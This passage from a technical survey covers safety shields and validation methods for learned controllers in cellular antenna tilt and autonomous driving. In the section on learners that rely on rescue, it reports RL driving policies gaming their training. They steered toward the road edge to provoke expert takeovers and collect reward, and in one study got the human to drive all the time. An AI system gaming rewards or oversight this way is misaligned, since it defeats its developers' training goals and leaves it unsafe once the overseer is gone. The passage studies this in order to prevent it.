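The k-shield also does not check individual actions. At k = 0.9, the learner makes one decision in ten, and its choice is carried out however bad it is. This suits antenna tilt, where an engineer can restore the old angle, but a driving planner that makes ten decisions a second would carry out one unchecked action per second on average.

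### Blocking tilts that could break a formula

Both Ericsson versions define safety by the KPIs or the reward. The tilt tool by Nikou and colleagues, also mostly from Ericsson, blocks actions that could break a formula in temporal logic. Its shield has to know where each action may lead, so the team builds a simplified model of the network:

1. They train a learner in simulation and keep the records of states, actions and results.
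2. They keep only the measurements that the formula mentions and divide each into ranges.
3. They count how often each action led from one combination of ranges to another, which gives an abstract Markov decision process.
4. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram that tracks whether a sequence of events still satisfies it.
5. The software combines the automaton with the abstract model and searches for paths that violate the formula.
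6. While the learner runs, the shield blocks any action with a 10% or higher chance of leading onto such a path.

Leaving out measurements keeps the search manageable. A full state in this simulation contains 15 to 45 measurements. If each is divided into ten ranges, 15 measurements have a million billion possible combinations, while three have 1,000.

With the shield, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6% for a formula about signal, coverage and quality. For another formula, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The shield therefore prevented about a quarter of the unsafe states in the first case and about a third in the second. The paper also reports that the first shield raised the total reward by 68.5%, but both printed totals are positive, which is impossible under the printed reward formula.

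The 10% threshold may explain some of the remaining violations. An action with a 9% chance of leading to a violation passes the check, and ten such actions in a row have a 61% chance of causing at least one violation if the risks are independent. Nikou and colleagues point out that an operator could lower the threshold, even to the point of blocking any action with a non-zero chance of violation.

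### When the model inside the shield is wrong

A lower threshold does not help if the abstract model is wrong. An unsafe outcome that never occurred in the simulated records has an estimated probability of zero, so even the strictest threshold allows an action that could cause it.

Leaving measurements out of the abstract model can also cause errors. Suppose tilting down breaks the formula in 5% of all records but in 40% of those where a neighbouring base station is out of service. If the model does not include the neighbour's status, the shield uses the 5% figure and lets the cell tilt down when the cell's coverage matters most. Nikou and colleagues leave this loss of accuracy for future work. They also want to attach confidence measures to the model and repeat the formal check as the learner changes.

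To correct the predictor, Aumayr and colleagues used varied training data. In both cases, someone also has to compare the shield's predictions with what happens on the live network. The records from the fourth step make this straightforward for antenna tilt, where each prediction can be checked within hours.

### Filtering a car's acceleration

In driving, a shield can use a physical formula, such as the RSS safe following distance, instead of a model learned from records. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of about 40 metres under the original assumptions in the earlier example.

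Suppose the gap is 45 metres and a learned planner keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². Ten times a second, a filter calculates what the gap and the required distance would be after the proposed step. The filter allows the first three proposals. The fourth would take the car to 20.8 m/s, which requires 45.1 metres when only 44.8 would remain, so the filter rejects it and substitutes a gentler acceleration or holds the speed.

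Zoon (2021) tested a shield of this kind in the CARLA driving simulator for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. The shield predicts the state after each action and checks whether it is safe. A second shield starts from the action of a known safe policy and lets the learner choose only within a range around that action. The range depends on how safe the current situation is.

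The learner had to drive straight along an empty lane, then along a lane with other vehicles. With either shield, it had no collisions during or after training, and it was about as efficient as an unshielded learner or more so. This shows that a shield can keep exploration safe from the first action onward. But a straight road is an easy case, because the shield has to predict little more than the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead.

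### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a more general way to build such a filter. An engineer defines a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter then finds the action $u$ closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{RL}}$ that does not let $h$ fall too fast:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{RL}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}+\alpha(h)\ge 0$$

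The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero as $h$ does, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

As an example, let $h$ be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, and let $\alpha(h)$ be $0.5h$ per second. The car travels at 20 m/s, 36 metres behind a vehicle doing 18 m/s, so $h$ is 6 metres and may fall by up to 3 metres per second. The condition therefore limits acceleration to 0.67 m/s². A proposed acceleration of 0.5 m/s² passes unchanged, and one of 2 m/s² is reduced to 0.67 m/s². At the same speeds but a gap of 31 metres, $h$ is 1 metre and the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more.

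The function $\alpha$ determines how cautious the filter is. If $\alpha(h)$ were $h$ per second instead of $0.5h$ per second, the filter would allow the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² at the 36-metre gap.

### When no safe action is left

Suppose the vehicle ahead is a wreck, and the car is approaching at 20 m/s from 36 metres away. The condition requires braking at 11.3 m/s². If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², no available action satisfies the filter, although full braking would stop the car in 25 metres.

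The function in this example is poor because it ignores the car's stopping distance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with control barrier functions. They are easy to use, but it is hard to find one that always leaves a permitted action given the limits on braking and steering. RSS addresses this by including the braking distance in the required gap, which works as long as the other car behaves as assumed.

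Other drivers will sometimes break the assumptions, so the software must also handle that case. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned policy with model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best trajectory over the next few seconds and carries out only its first action. The policy supplies a starting trajectory, and the controller computes the one the car drives, subject to constraints against collisions.

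If no trajectory satisfies the constraints, the controller may relax them. Each constraint has a slack variable that measures how far the trajectory violates it, and the controller's objective penalizes the violation. The controller therefore always returns some trajectory. Additional slack variables create a margin around other vehicles that the car enters only if necessary. However, this method turns hard limits into penalties, and someone has to choose their weights.

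The learned trajectory also makes the controller less conservative. To compute quickly, the controller searches only near its starting trajectory. If it starts from its previous solution, it may keep following a slow lorry because overtaking is too far from that solution for the search to reach. If the learned trajectory proposes a lane change, the controller can search near that instead. In a highway scenario, combining the two was safer and performed better than using either alone.

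For antennas, a person can deal with an impossible requirement in advance, as Nikou and colleagues do by trying other formulas, and the network can leave its antennas unchanged in the meantime. A car at 20 m/s has no neutral action, because it travels another 20 metres every second even if the controller does nothing. A rulebook's ranked rules are therefore more useful on the road than a list of conditions that must all hold, because the ranking always identifies a least bad trajectory.

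### When the shield is too cautious

A filter that rejects too many actions makes a car slow or leaves it stuck. This can happen in dense traffic, where cautious assumptions about each vehicle add up. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, also note that a filter becomes hard to compute when many vehicles interact. Six vehicles at a junction form 15 pairs and 20 vehicles form 190, and each vehicle's safe action depends on what the others do.

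They address this by training a policy that needs less correction. At each training step, they check whether the policy's action satisfies the barrier condition and subtract a penalty from the reward if it doesn't. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum. In simulations of a four-way junction, they compared this reward with two common ones, which penalise short distances or short times to collision.

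| Safety part of the reward | Best total score | Corrections a filter would have made | Average score over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 8.5 | 1.3% | 7.2 |
| Time to collision | 7.7 | 1.9% | −2.3 |
| Distance | 4.5 | 10.0% | −2.8 |

The score counts vehicles that get through the junction in a minute, minus collisions and a small penalty for rough driving. With good settings, the time-to-collision reward scored close to the barrier reward. The barrier reward's clearer advantage is that it worked with every setting the team tried, so a developer would need less time to tune it.

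As expected, a policy trained on the barrier condition satisfies it more often. The team calculated the corrections without applying them, so the study does not show how the vehicles would drive with the policy and filter combined. The simulation also used model vehicles with a 16-centimetre wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s, which received each other's positions by radio.

### Waymo's validation layer

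Waymo says it uses a check of this kind on public roads, but the only sources for this here are the company's own posts. In 2025, Waymo wrote that its cars have a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories its generative driving model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that this layer is itself AI-based, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

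Neither post reports how many trajectories the layer rejects, how many of those are safe, or what the car does instead. The 2025 post claims more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which means some crashes still happen. That figure covers the whole system, so the layer's contribution can't be determined from it.

How much the checking layer helps depends on how independent its errors are of the driving model's. Suppose, for illustration, that the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the check misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the two errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals occur because the car's sensors or perception software missed an object, and the check relies on the same information and so misses them too, one gets through about every 100,000 miles.

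Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but according to its 2025 post, the driving model produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The model and the layer may therefore share some errors. A learned checker is also harder to inspect after a collision than the RSS formula.

Waymo uses its plan-checking layer to argue against competitors whose networks turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo, which has a head start, and that its experience does not settle the debate. The argument for checking a plan before carrying it out is sound whoever makes it, but Waymo's account of how well its own check works is still only a claim.

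### A learner that relies on rescue

A person, or a policy that drives well, can also act as the shield. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled their method on a driving instructor. The learner drives until it chooses an action that the expert would be very unlikely to take. The expert then takes over, and the learner trains on the expert's actions as well as its own.

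In most of the experiments, the expert was a trained policy in a driving simulator. The learner practised for about 11 hours of simulated driving on 100 scenes, and the team then tested it on 50 new ones without the expert. The cost below counts collisions and similar failures per trip:

| Controller | Trips completed | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| Learner with expert takeovers | 85% | 0.56 |
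| SAC with a Lagrangian limit on cost | 65% | 2.21 |
| Copy of the expert's driving | 57% | 0.13 |
| Learner with takeovers triggered by short distances | 57% | 0.91 |
| Learner with takeovers but no limit on their number | 0% | 1.00 |

The guarded learner had almost no failures during training and ended up nearly as successful as its expert, with fewer collisions. The imitator had the lowest cost, but it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with the guarded learner's 28 km/h, and often did not reach its destination.

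The last row is the most important for anyone who plans to train behind a shield. When takeovers carried no penalty, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. This made the expert take over, and the policy received the reward for the expert's progress. Without the expert, the policy left the road every time.

Peng and colleagues prevented this by limiting the number of takeovers, so their method also trains under a constraint. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, using the PID method to damp its swings. With the basic multiplier, without PID, the success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

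*Safe Driving* used a human expert only in a preliminary test on one map, where the learner completed 90% of trips after about 50 minutes of driving. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) relied on human takeovers throughout. Without a penalty for takeovers, the learner got the human to drive all the time and then ran off the road in testing.

Zoon tried two other ways to stop a learner from proposing blocked actions. One adds made-up experiences to the training data, and the other changes the function that training minimises. Both worked in the two straight-road scenarios. Xu and Alrifaee's barrier reward serves the same purpose, since it penalises the proposal whether or not a filter would have corrected it.

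How well a guard protects the learner also depends on the expert's skill. When Peng and colleagues used experts that completed only 60% or 30% of trips, the learner had more failures in training. They prove an upper limit on those failures, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a takeover threshold of 0.05, that limit is at least 21 times as high as for the expert driving alone. A higher threshold lowers the limit but leaves the learner less room to explore, and the learner's performance fell in the experiments.

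### Learning from late and needless takeovers

A human driver supervising the car may take over too late or when the car's plan was fine. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. *Copilot Optimization* allows for badly timed takeovers by reducing the penalty when the learner's action was similar to the human's.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in records from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A driver or safety tester supervised each car, which saved the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. The team had 11,162 usable recordings. Most takeovers concerned navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

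Simply copying what happened would teach the model to respond as late as the driver did. If a driver started braking two seconds too late, the recording shows a car that carries on towards the obstacle and then brakes hard. The team therefore looked for a better example to learn from:

1. They moved the driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, in five versions.
2. They added the model's own 32 plans and three altered copies of each, in case the takeover was unnecessary or the earlier correction would have left the road.
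3. They trained a second network to score all these paths. It learned to prefer paths close to good driving and to mark down what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover.
4. They replaced the recorded path with the best-scoring one, but only in those six seconds and only if its score was clearly higher. This changed about a third of the examples there.
5. They retrained the planning part of the driving model on the result.

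The training involves no trial and error on the road, and the finished model needs no extra computing in the car. The team tested it in closed-loop simulation on 587 difficult scenarios rebuilt from other takeovers:

| Model | All scenarios | Unprotected left turns | Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70.87% | 42.55% | 40.82% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.30% | 63.83% | 38.78% |
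| Copying the improved examples | 81.60% | 72.34% | 51.02% |

Failures fell from 171 to 108, and direct copying achieved less than half of that improvement. In one scenario, the old model braked at about 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian and hit them. The updated model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

The gain depends on settings that the team compared on the same test scenarios, so 81.60% may be slightly optimistic. Success was only about 76% with three earlier versions of each correction instead of five. The other vehicles in the simulation also followed their recordings and could not react. The updated model still failed in almost half the scenarios where it had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic, so the car would still need a driver ready to take over.

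## Testing a learned controller against the one it would replace

Before releasing a learned controller, a developer has to show that it is at least as safe as what it would replace. A cellular operator can often do this by counting dropped calls under each controller. Road deaths are so rare that counting enough of them for a comparison can take longer than a version of the driving software stays in use. Developers of driving software therefore rely on indirect tests, each of which depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

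### Hundreds of millions of miles without a death

If a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. An engineer who has seen no deaths in n miles can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate still possible is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

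NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2025. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. It would need about 431 million miles if there were one death, and about 572 million if there were two.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, is the usual reference for this argument in driving. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, whose 2013 rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Any death would increase the distance needed. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than people, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that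 they were safer, and 215 billion if they were 5% safer.

Less serious events happen more often, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Their estimates in years are out of date because fleets have grown, but the mileages still apply. Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles are enough for a useful comparison of injuries. For deaths, even a record of none over that distance would only show that the rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit above the human rate.

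*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism matters little for the 11-billion-mile estimate, because that distance would include about 99 deaths. It matters more for very safe cars. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the RAND formula gives about 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that even a car with no deaths would need.

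### Why each update weakens the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Suppose a fleet drives 273 million miles without a death but uses ten software versions for equal distances. The latest version has driven only 27.3 million of those miles. On their own, they show only that its death rate is below 11 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

The developer can count the miles driven by the earlier version only if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, which is what the test was meant to establish. It is hard to argue that a retrained neural network is no worse, because retraining it to handle roadworks better may also change how it behaves at junctions.

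In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If the mileage could not support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

The human benchmark changes as well. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.19 in 2024. It also varies with the season, ranging from 0.99 in the first quarter of 2014 to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. A fleet that drove only from January to March and compared itself with that year's average of 1.08 would have an advantage of about 8%.

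### False collisions in recorded scenes

The cheapest substitute for road testing is to run the new software on recorded scenes. An open-loop test compares the path the planner proposes at each moment with the path the human driver took. The car never follows the planner's path, so the test relies on the assumption that a planner that stays close to human paths would also drive well.

A planner that predicts human paths well may still drive badly, as PDM-Open did despite predicting them best. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a slightly wrong path can stall the car or steer it into another vehicle's way.

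In a replay test, the car follows its own plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements, as in the simulator Lu and colleagues used for training. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting false collisions the "ghost effect".

For example, two cars wait at a red light, five metres apart. In the recording, the front car sets off as the light changes and the one behind follows a second later, both accelerating at 2 m/s². If the software under test controls the front car and sets off two seconds late, the replayed car behind hits it four seconds after the light changes, although a real driver would have waited.

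In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Lao Siji*) tried making their car stop where the human driver had stopped, and for as long, but its score did not clearly improve. Traffic lights did not count in the scoring, so stopping at a red light did not raise the score, and a car that stopped correctly but set off late was hit from behind. A developer who relied on that score could choose a car that runs red lights.

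Replay can also hide faults. If a pedestrian in the recording waited for the human driver to pass, they will also wait for the new planner, however slowly it approaches.

### Whether benchmark scores predict driving

Gao and colleagues tested their own planner and several others on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and in closed-loop simulators with realistic images. Lao Siji, their planner, is an adaptation of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. All scores below are on a scale up to 100:

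| Planner | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim (closed loop) | HUGSIM (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.5 | 28.0 |
| TransFuser, retrained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 90.7 | 46.0 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 37.7 | 18.2 |

AutoVLA, TransFuser and Lao Siji score within a point of one another on NAVSIM, but their AlpaSim scores range from 18.5 to 90.7. Some of that difference comes from training, because only TransFuser and Lao Siji were trained in AlpaSim. HUGSIM is a fairer comparison because neither was trained there. DrivoR, the best planner on NAVSIM, still did much worse on HUGSIM than TransFuser and Lao Siji. Gao and colleagues did not calculate a correlation because only six planners had scores on both kinds of test. The results suggest that an open-loop score can identify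 a very weak planner but is a poor way to choose between good ones.

Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. In HUGSIM, unmodified openpilot had the best collision-avoidance score, but it often stalled, which inflated that score. It completed only 22% of its routes on average.

The score also depends on the software around the planner. Lao Siji includes a hand-written rule that limits its speed behind another vehicle. Without the rule, at-fault front collisions occurred in 76 of 433 AlpaSim scenes, up from 15. Hu and colleagues left a learned planner unchanged but added software that adjusted and checked its plans. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and the driving score rose from 42 to 56. A developer therefore has to test the complete system that will go into the car, and test it again if any part changes.

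Small differences in score may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues compared versions of Lao Siji scene by scene, so that each version faced the same difficulties. Even so, they treated differences of less than 2 points as unresolved when they had three training runs of each version, and less than 3.4 points when they had one. They had also used the 433 scenes to choose their settings, so the final score is somewhat inflated. The competition's private test, where an earlier version came third, is better evidence.

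The 3/n rule also applies to simulation. A planner that passed all 433 scenes could still fail in up to 0.7% of similar scenes. Billions of simulated miles would give a far tighter limit, but only on the crash rate in the simulator. The result carries over to the road only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

Yan and colleagues' simulator generates other road users' reactions as the scene unfolds. This reduces false collisions, although Yan and colleagues say nobody has eliminated them. A written instruction can make the other road users yield or rush ahead in response to the same manoeuvre. But the tester has to decide how many drivers should be aggressive, and a planner's crash rate could change considerably with that choice.

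### Searching for failures on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, both in simulators and on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around the car under test to create danger. These vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments they become more likely to do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car.

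Counting the resulting crashes directly would exaggerate the danger, so the method gives each crash a weight:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{crash}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the sequence of events $x_i$ in ordinary traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles on the road and once in 100 miles in the test, each crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

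Feng and colleagues drove a real car on test tracks while software surrounded it with simulated vehicles. They report that this method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to deaths on public roads, 273 million miles of driving would fall to between 2,730 and 273,000 miles.

That condition may well not hold, because the estimate depends on knowing how often each hazard occurs in ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as they do in the model, crashes after cut-ins will be twice as common as predicted. The search can also find only failures that surrounding vehicles can provoke, so it would miss a camera dazzled by low sun unless the testers had included sunlight.

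Without the weights, a search still gives engineers a list of faults to fix, but not a crash rate. The list is also a poor way to compare two versions of the software. If the scenes are all ones in which the old version crashed, the new version can hardly look worse, even if it has faults of its own. The Test14-hard driving scenarios were unfair to PDM-Closed for the same reason. It would be fairer to search equally hard for failures in each version.

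### Judging a new policy from old records

The same weighting can estimate how a new policy would have performed in situations that an existing controller has already recorded. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its basic form is

$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward in record $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the baseline that made the recorded decisions. Records of actions that the new policy would take more often count for more.

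As an invented example, suppose an operator has 1,000 records of single tilt decisions made in similar conditions:

| Action | Baseline's share | New policy's share | Weight per record | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the antenna alone | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | −0.30 |
| Tilt up | 9% | 40% | 4.4 | −0.20 |
| Tilt down | 1% | 10% | 10 | −0.50 |

The baseline averaged −0.293, and the estimate for the new policy is −0.28, which is slightly better. However, only ten records cover tilting down. Because the weights are uneven, the estimate is about as precise as one from 327 records collected under the new policy.

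The method fails if the baseline never took an action that the new policy would take. Suppose the baseline left the antenna alone 91% of the time, tilted it up 9% of the time and never tilted it down. The estimate for the new policy is then −0.23, because the 10% of its decisions that tilt the antenna down add nothing to the sum. Zero is the best possible reward here, so the formula in effect treats every downward tilt as perfect. If tilting down actually earned −1.00, the new policy would average −0.33, which is worse than the baseline's −0.291, even though the estimate shows a clear improvement.

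Existing antenna tilt controllers mostly leave the tilt unchanged, so their records contain little data for judging a learned controller that would change it. An operator can collect more useful data by having the existing controller occasionally choose a different safe action and by storing the probability of each choice.

For driving, the weights become unusable because the formula multiplies together one ratio for every decision. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 150 decisions in a 15-second clip. Even if the two policies differ so little that each ratio is either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal chances, 10,000 recorded clips give an estimate only about as precise as 28 equally weighted clips would. This is because a few clips with enormous weights determine the result. More stable versions of the method rely on a learned model of what the missing actions would have done, and that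 model can be wrong.

### Comparing cells in a working network

An operator can also run both controllers and compare their results. Suppose the old controller drops 1% of calls and the operator will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points. If the two controllers are equally good and calls fail independently, about 122,000 calls under each give an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase with 95% confidence. A large network handles that many calls quickly, so the difficulty is making the comparison fair.

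A before-and-after comparison is usually unfair because other conditions change too. Traffic grows, people travel during holidays, and leaves that weaken radio signals appear in spring. Suppose dropped calls rise from 1.0% to 1.1% in the months after a new tilt controller takes over, while in similar cells under the old controller they rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. The new controller probably prevented some of the increase, but a before-and-after comparison would make it look harmful.

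Operators therefore need comparison cells, and ideally they would choose at random which cells get the new controller. If there are too few cells for chance to produce similar groups, operators can pair cells with similar traffic, terrain and past performance, then randomly choose one from each pair to get the new controller. Letting engineers pick the cells is risky because they may pick those where they expect the controller to do well.

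Randomising single cells doesn't prevent interference between them. Suppose a cell with the new controller delivers 5% more data, partly by extending its beam, and its neighbour under the old controller delivers 3% less. The comparison shows an advantage of 8 percentage points, but the average over the two cells rises by 1%. If every cell used the new controller, that gain could disappear.

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of neighbouring cells to one controller and exclude the cells along the borders from the analysis. This reduces statistical power, because cells in a group share the same weather, events and faults. With 21 cells per group and a correlation of 0.2 between the results of cells in the same group, 2,100 cells provide about as much information as 420 independent ones.

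An operator can also switch an entire area between controllers in a random order and ignore the first measurements after each switch. The periods between switches could be minutes long for link adaptation, but they would have to be days or weeks long for antenna tilt, and the operator would need to restore the old angles each time.

A live trial of Illian and colleagues' learned cell-selection policy for Petrópolis would have to compare whole areas or time periods rather than randomise cells within the city. The policy sets the same six values for every cell, and they note that a change to one parameter can cascade through the network. Their simulated comparison had a reasonable baseline, since the operator had tuned its settings for Petrópolis.

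Their reward function also shows why a separate test is necessary. During training, it compares the policy mainly with a moving average of the policy's own past results. A policy can keep improving on those results and still perform worse than the operator's settings.

### Link adaptation in unfamiliar conditions

A controller that passes a trial in one place may fail in another. Demirel and colleagues examined this for link adaptation by training two policies with the same network design and the same amount of simulated data. The general policy saw many kinds of cells, phones and traffic. The specialised one saw only phones that always had data waiting. The team compared both with outer-loop link adaptation, set to the usual 10% error target, in five test scenarios:

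| Test scenario | Result for the general policy |
|---|---|
| One cell and one phone, at distances from 40 to 1,250 metres | 2 to 5.5% more data than the existing method |
| Three cells, phones with data always waiting | About 10% more than the existing method, similar to the specialised policy |
| Three cells, traffic in bursts | Gains about four times the specialised policy's |
| Three cells, phones moving at 100 to 200 km/h | About 20% more than the existing method, similar to the specialised policy |
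| Nine cells, mixed traffic | Gains about twice the specialised policy's |

The specialised policy did well in conditions like those it had trained on, so testing only in those would have missed its weakness. With a single phone close to the base station, it failed to recognise a nearly perfect signal, chose data rates that were too low and delivered less data than the existing method. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether the fourfold and twofold figures refer to the amount of data delivered or to the improvement over the existing method.

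The tests also varied in how unfamiliar they were. Training included speeds of up to 108 km/h, so the fastest test phones were outside the training range, and the mixed traffic included types that were new to the policy. But many other settings, such as the cell radius and bandwidth, came from the same lists as in training. All the test phones had the same type of receiver, although phones differ in practice, and the same simulator produced the training and test data. The study is good evidence that varied training helps within a simulator, but it doesn't show that the policy would carry over to a real network.

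The size of the test network also matters, because a trial in a handful of cells could miss a difference that appears in a larger network. Demirel and colleagues tried a version of the policy that takes in the layout of the surrounding cells through an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each cell. It did no better than the ordinary version in the smallest network but delivered about 30% more data with nine cells.

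The choice of measurement also affects the result of the comparison. When the reward had no penalty for failed packets, the policy had the best spectral efficiency of the three settings tested, but more than 10% of its packets failed and it delivered less data overall. With a strong penalty, only a few per cent of packets failed, but the policy was too cautious and again delivered less data. An operator who tested only spectral efficiency would have chosen the policy with the most failures. Unlike the method it would replace, the learned policy also has no error target, so the operator has to check its error rate separately.

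### Whose performance to match

The previous version is the natural baseline for a software update because it has driven the same cars in the same places, and the developer can run both versions on identical scenes. But if each update can be up to 2% worse than the last and still pass, ten updates could make the car 22% worse. Comparing every tenth version with the original would expose the decline.

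A first release is compared with human drivers, whose average death rate is a low standard. The US rate includes drunk-driving crashes, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Excluding those crashes would lower the 2025 rate to roughly 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the number of miles a test needs without a death to about 460 million. The US rate also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

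The traffic death rate against which a learned driver is compared depends on the place and on who does the counting. In the first half of 2026, the rate was 0.88 per 100 million miles in Illinois and 1.02 nationally, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which cites NHTSA. A fleet in Illinois that matched the national average would have a death rate 16% higher than the state's. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives a national rate of 1.12 for the same months.

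A careful, sober driver is a better standard for a machine that can't get drunk or tired. But no agency publishes a death rate for such drivers, so testers have to describe how one would behave in particular situations and check whether the car does at least as well.

In a network, an average over cells can hide a failure in one of them, just as an average over hours can hide an outage. A new controller could lower the dropped-call rate from 1% to 0.9% in 99 cells, raise it to 8% in the hundredth and still improve the average.

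Some of a month's worst cells are there only through bad luck, and they will probably improve the next month under any controller. If an operator installs the new controller in the ten worst cells and they improve, that is little evidence that the new controller is better. The operator should compare them with equally bad cells that keep the old controller. Before the trial begins, the operator should also list the cells that need special protection.

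### What companies and standards require

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the twelve acceptance criteria the company uses to decide whether a release is ready. Waymo applies them before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles. The criteria cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will operate, keeps known risks acceptably low and has monitoring that can detect new ones. Waymo says no single measurement is enough. A steering committee and a safety board review whether the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance, and the company later checks its predictions against data from the road.

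This approach suits the statistical constraints, since Waymo cannot wait to drive hundreds of millions of miles before each update. But the company writes the criteria, sets the targets and judges its own results. The announcement gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a particular release should have passed.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It adds to the existing standards for faulty electronics and for functions that work as designed but still cause danger. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their training and test data suit those requirements, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a training method.

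UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is more concrete. As first adopted in 2020, for speeds of up to 60 km/h, it required a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as its reference for which collisions a car should be able to prevent. In 2026 the UN's vehicle forum took up a broader regulation on automated driving systems, built around a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

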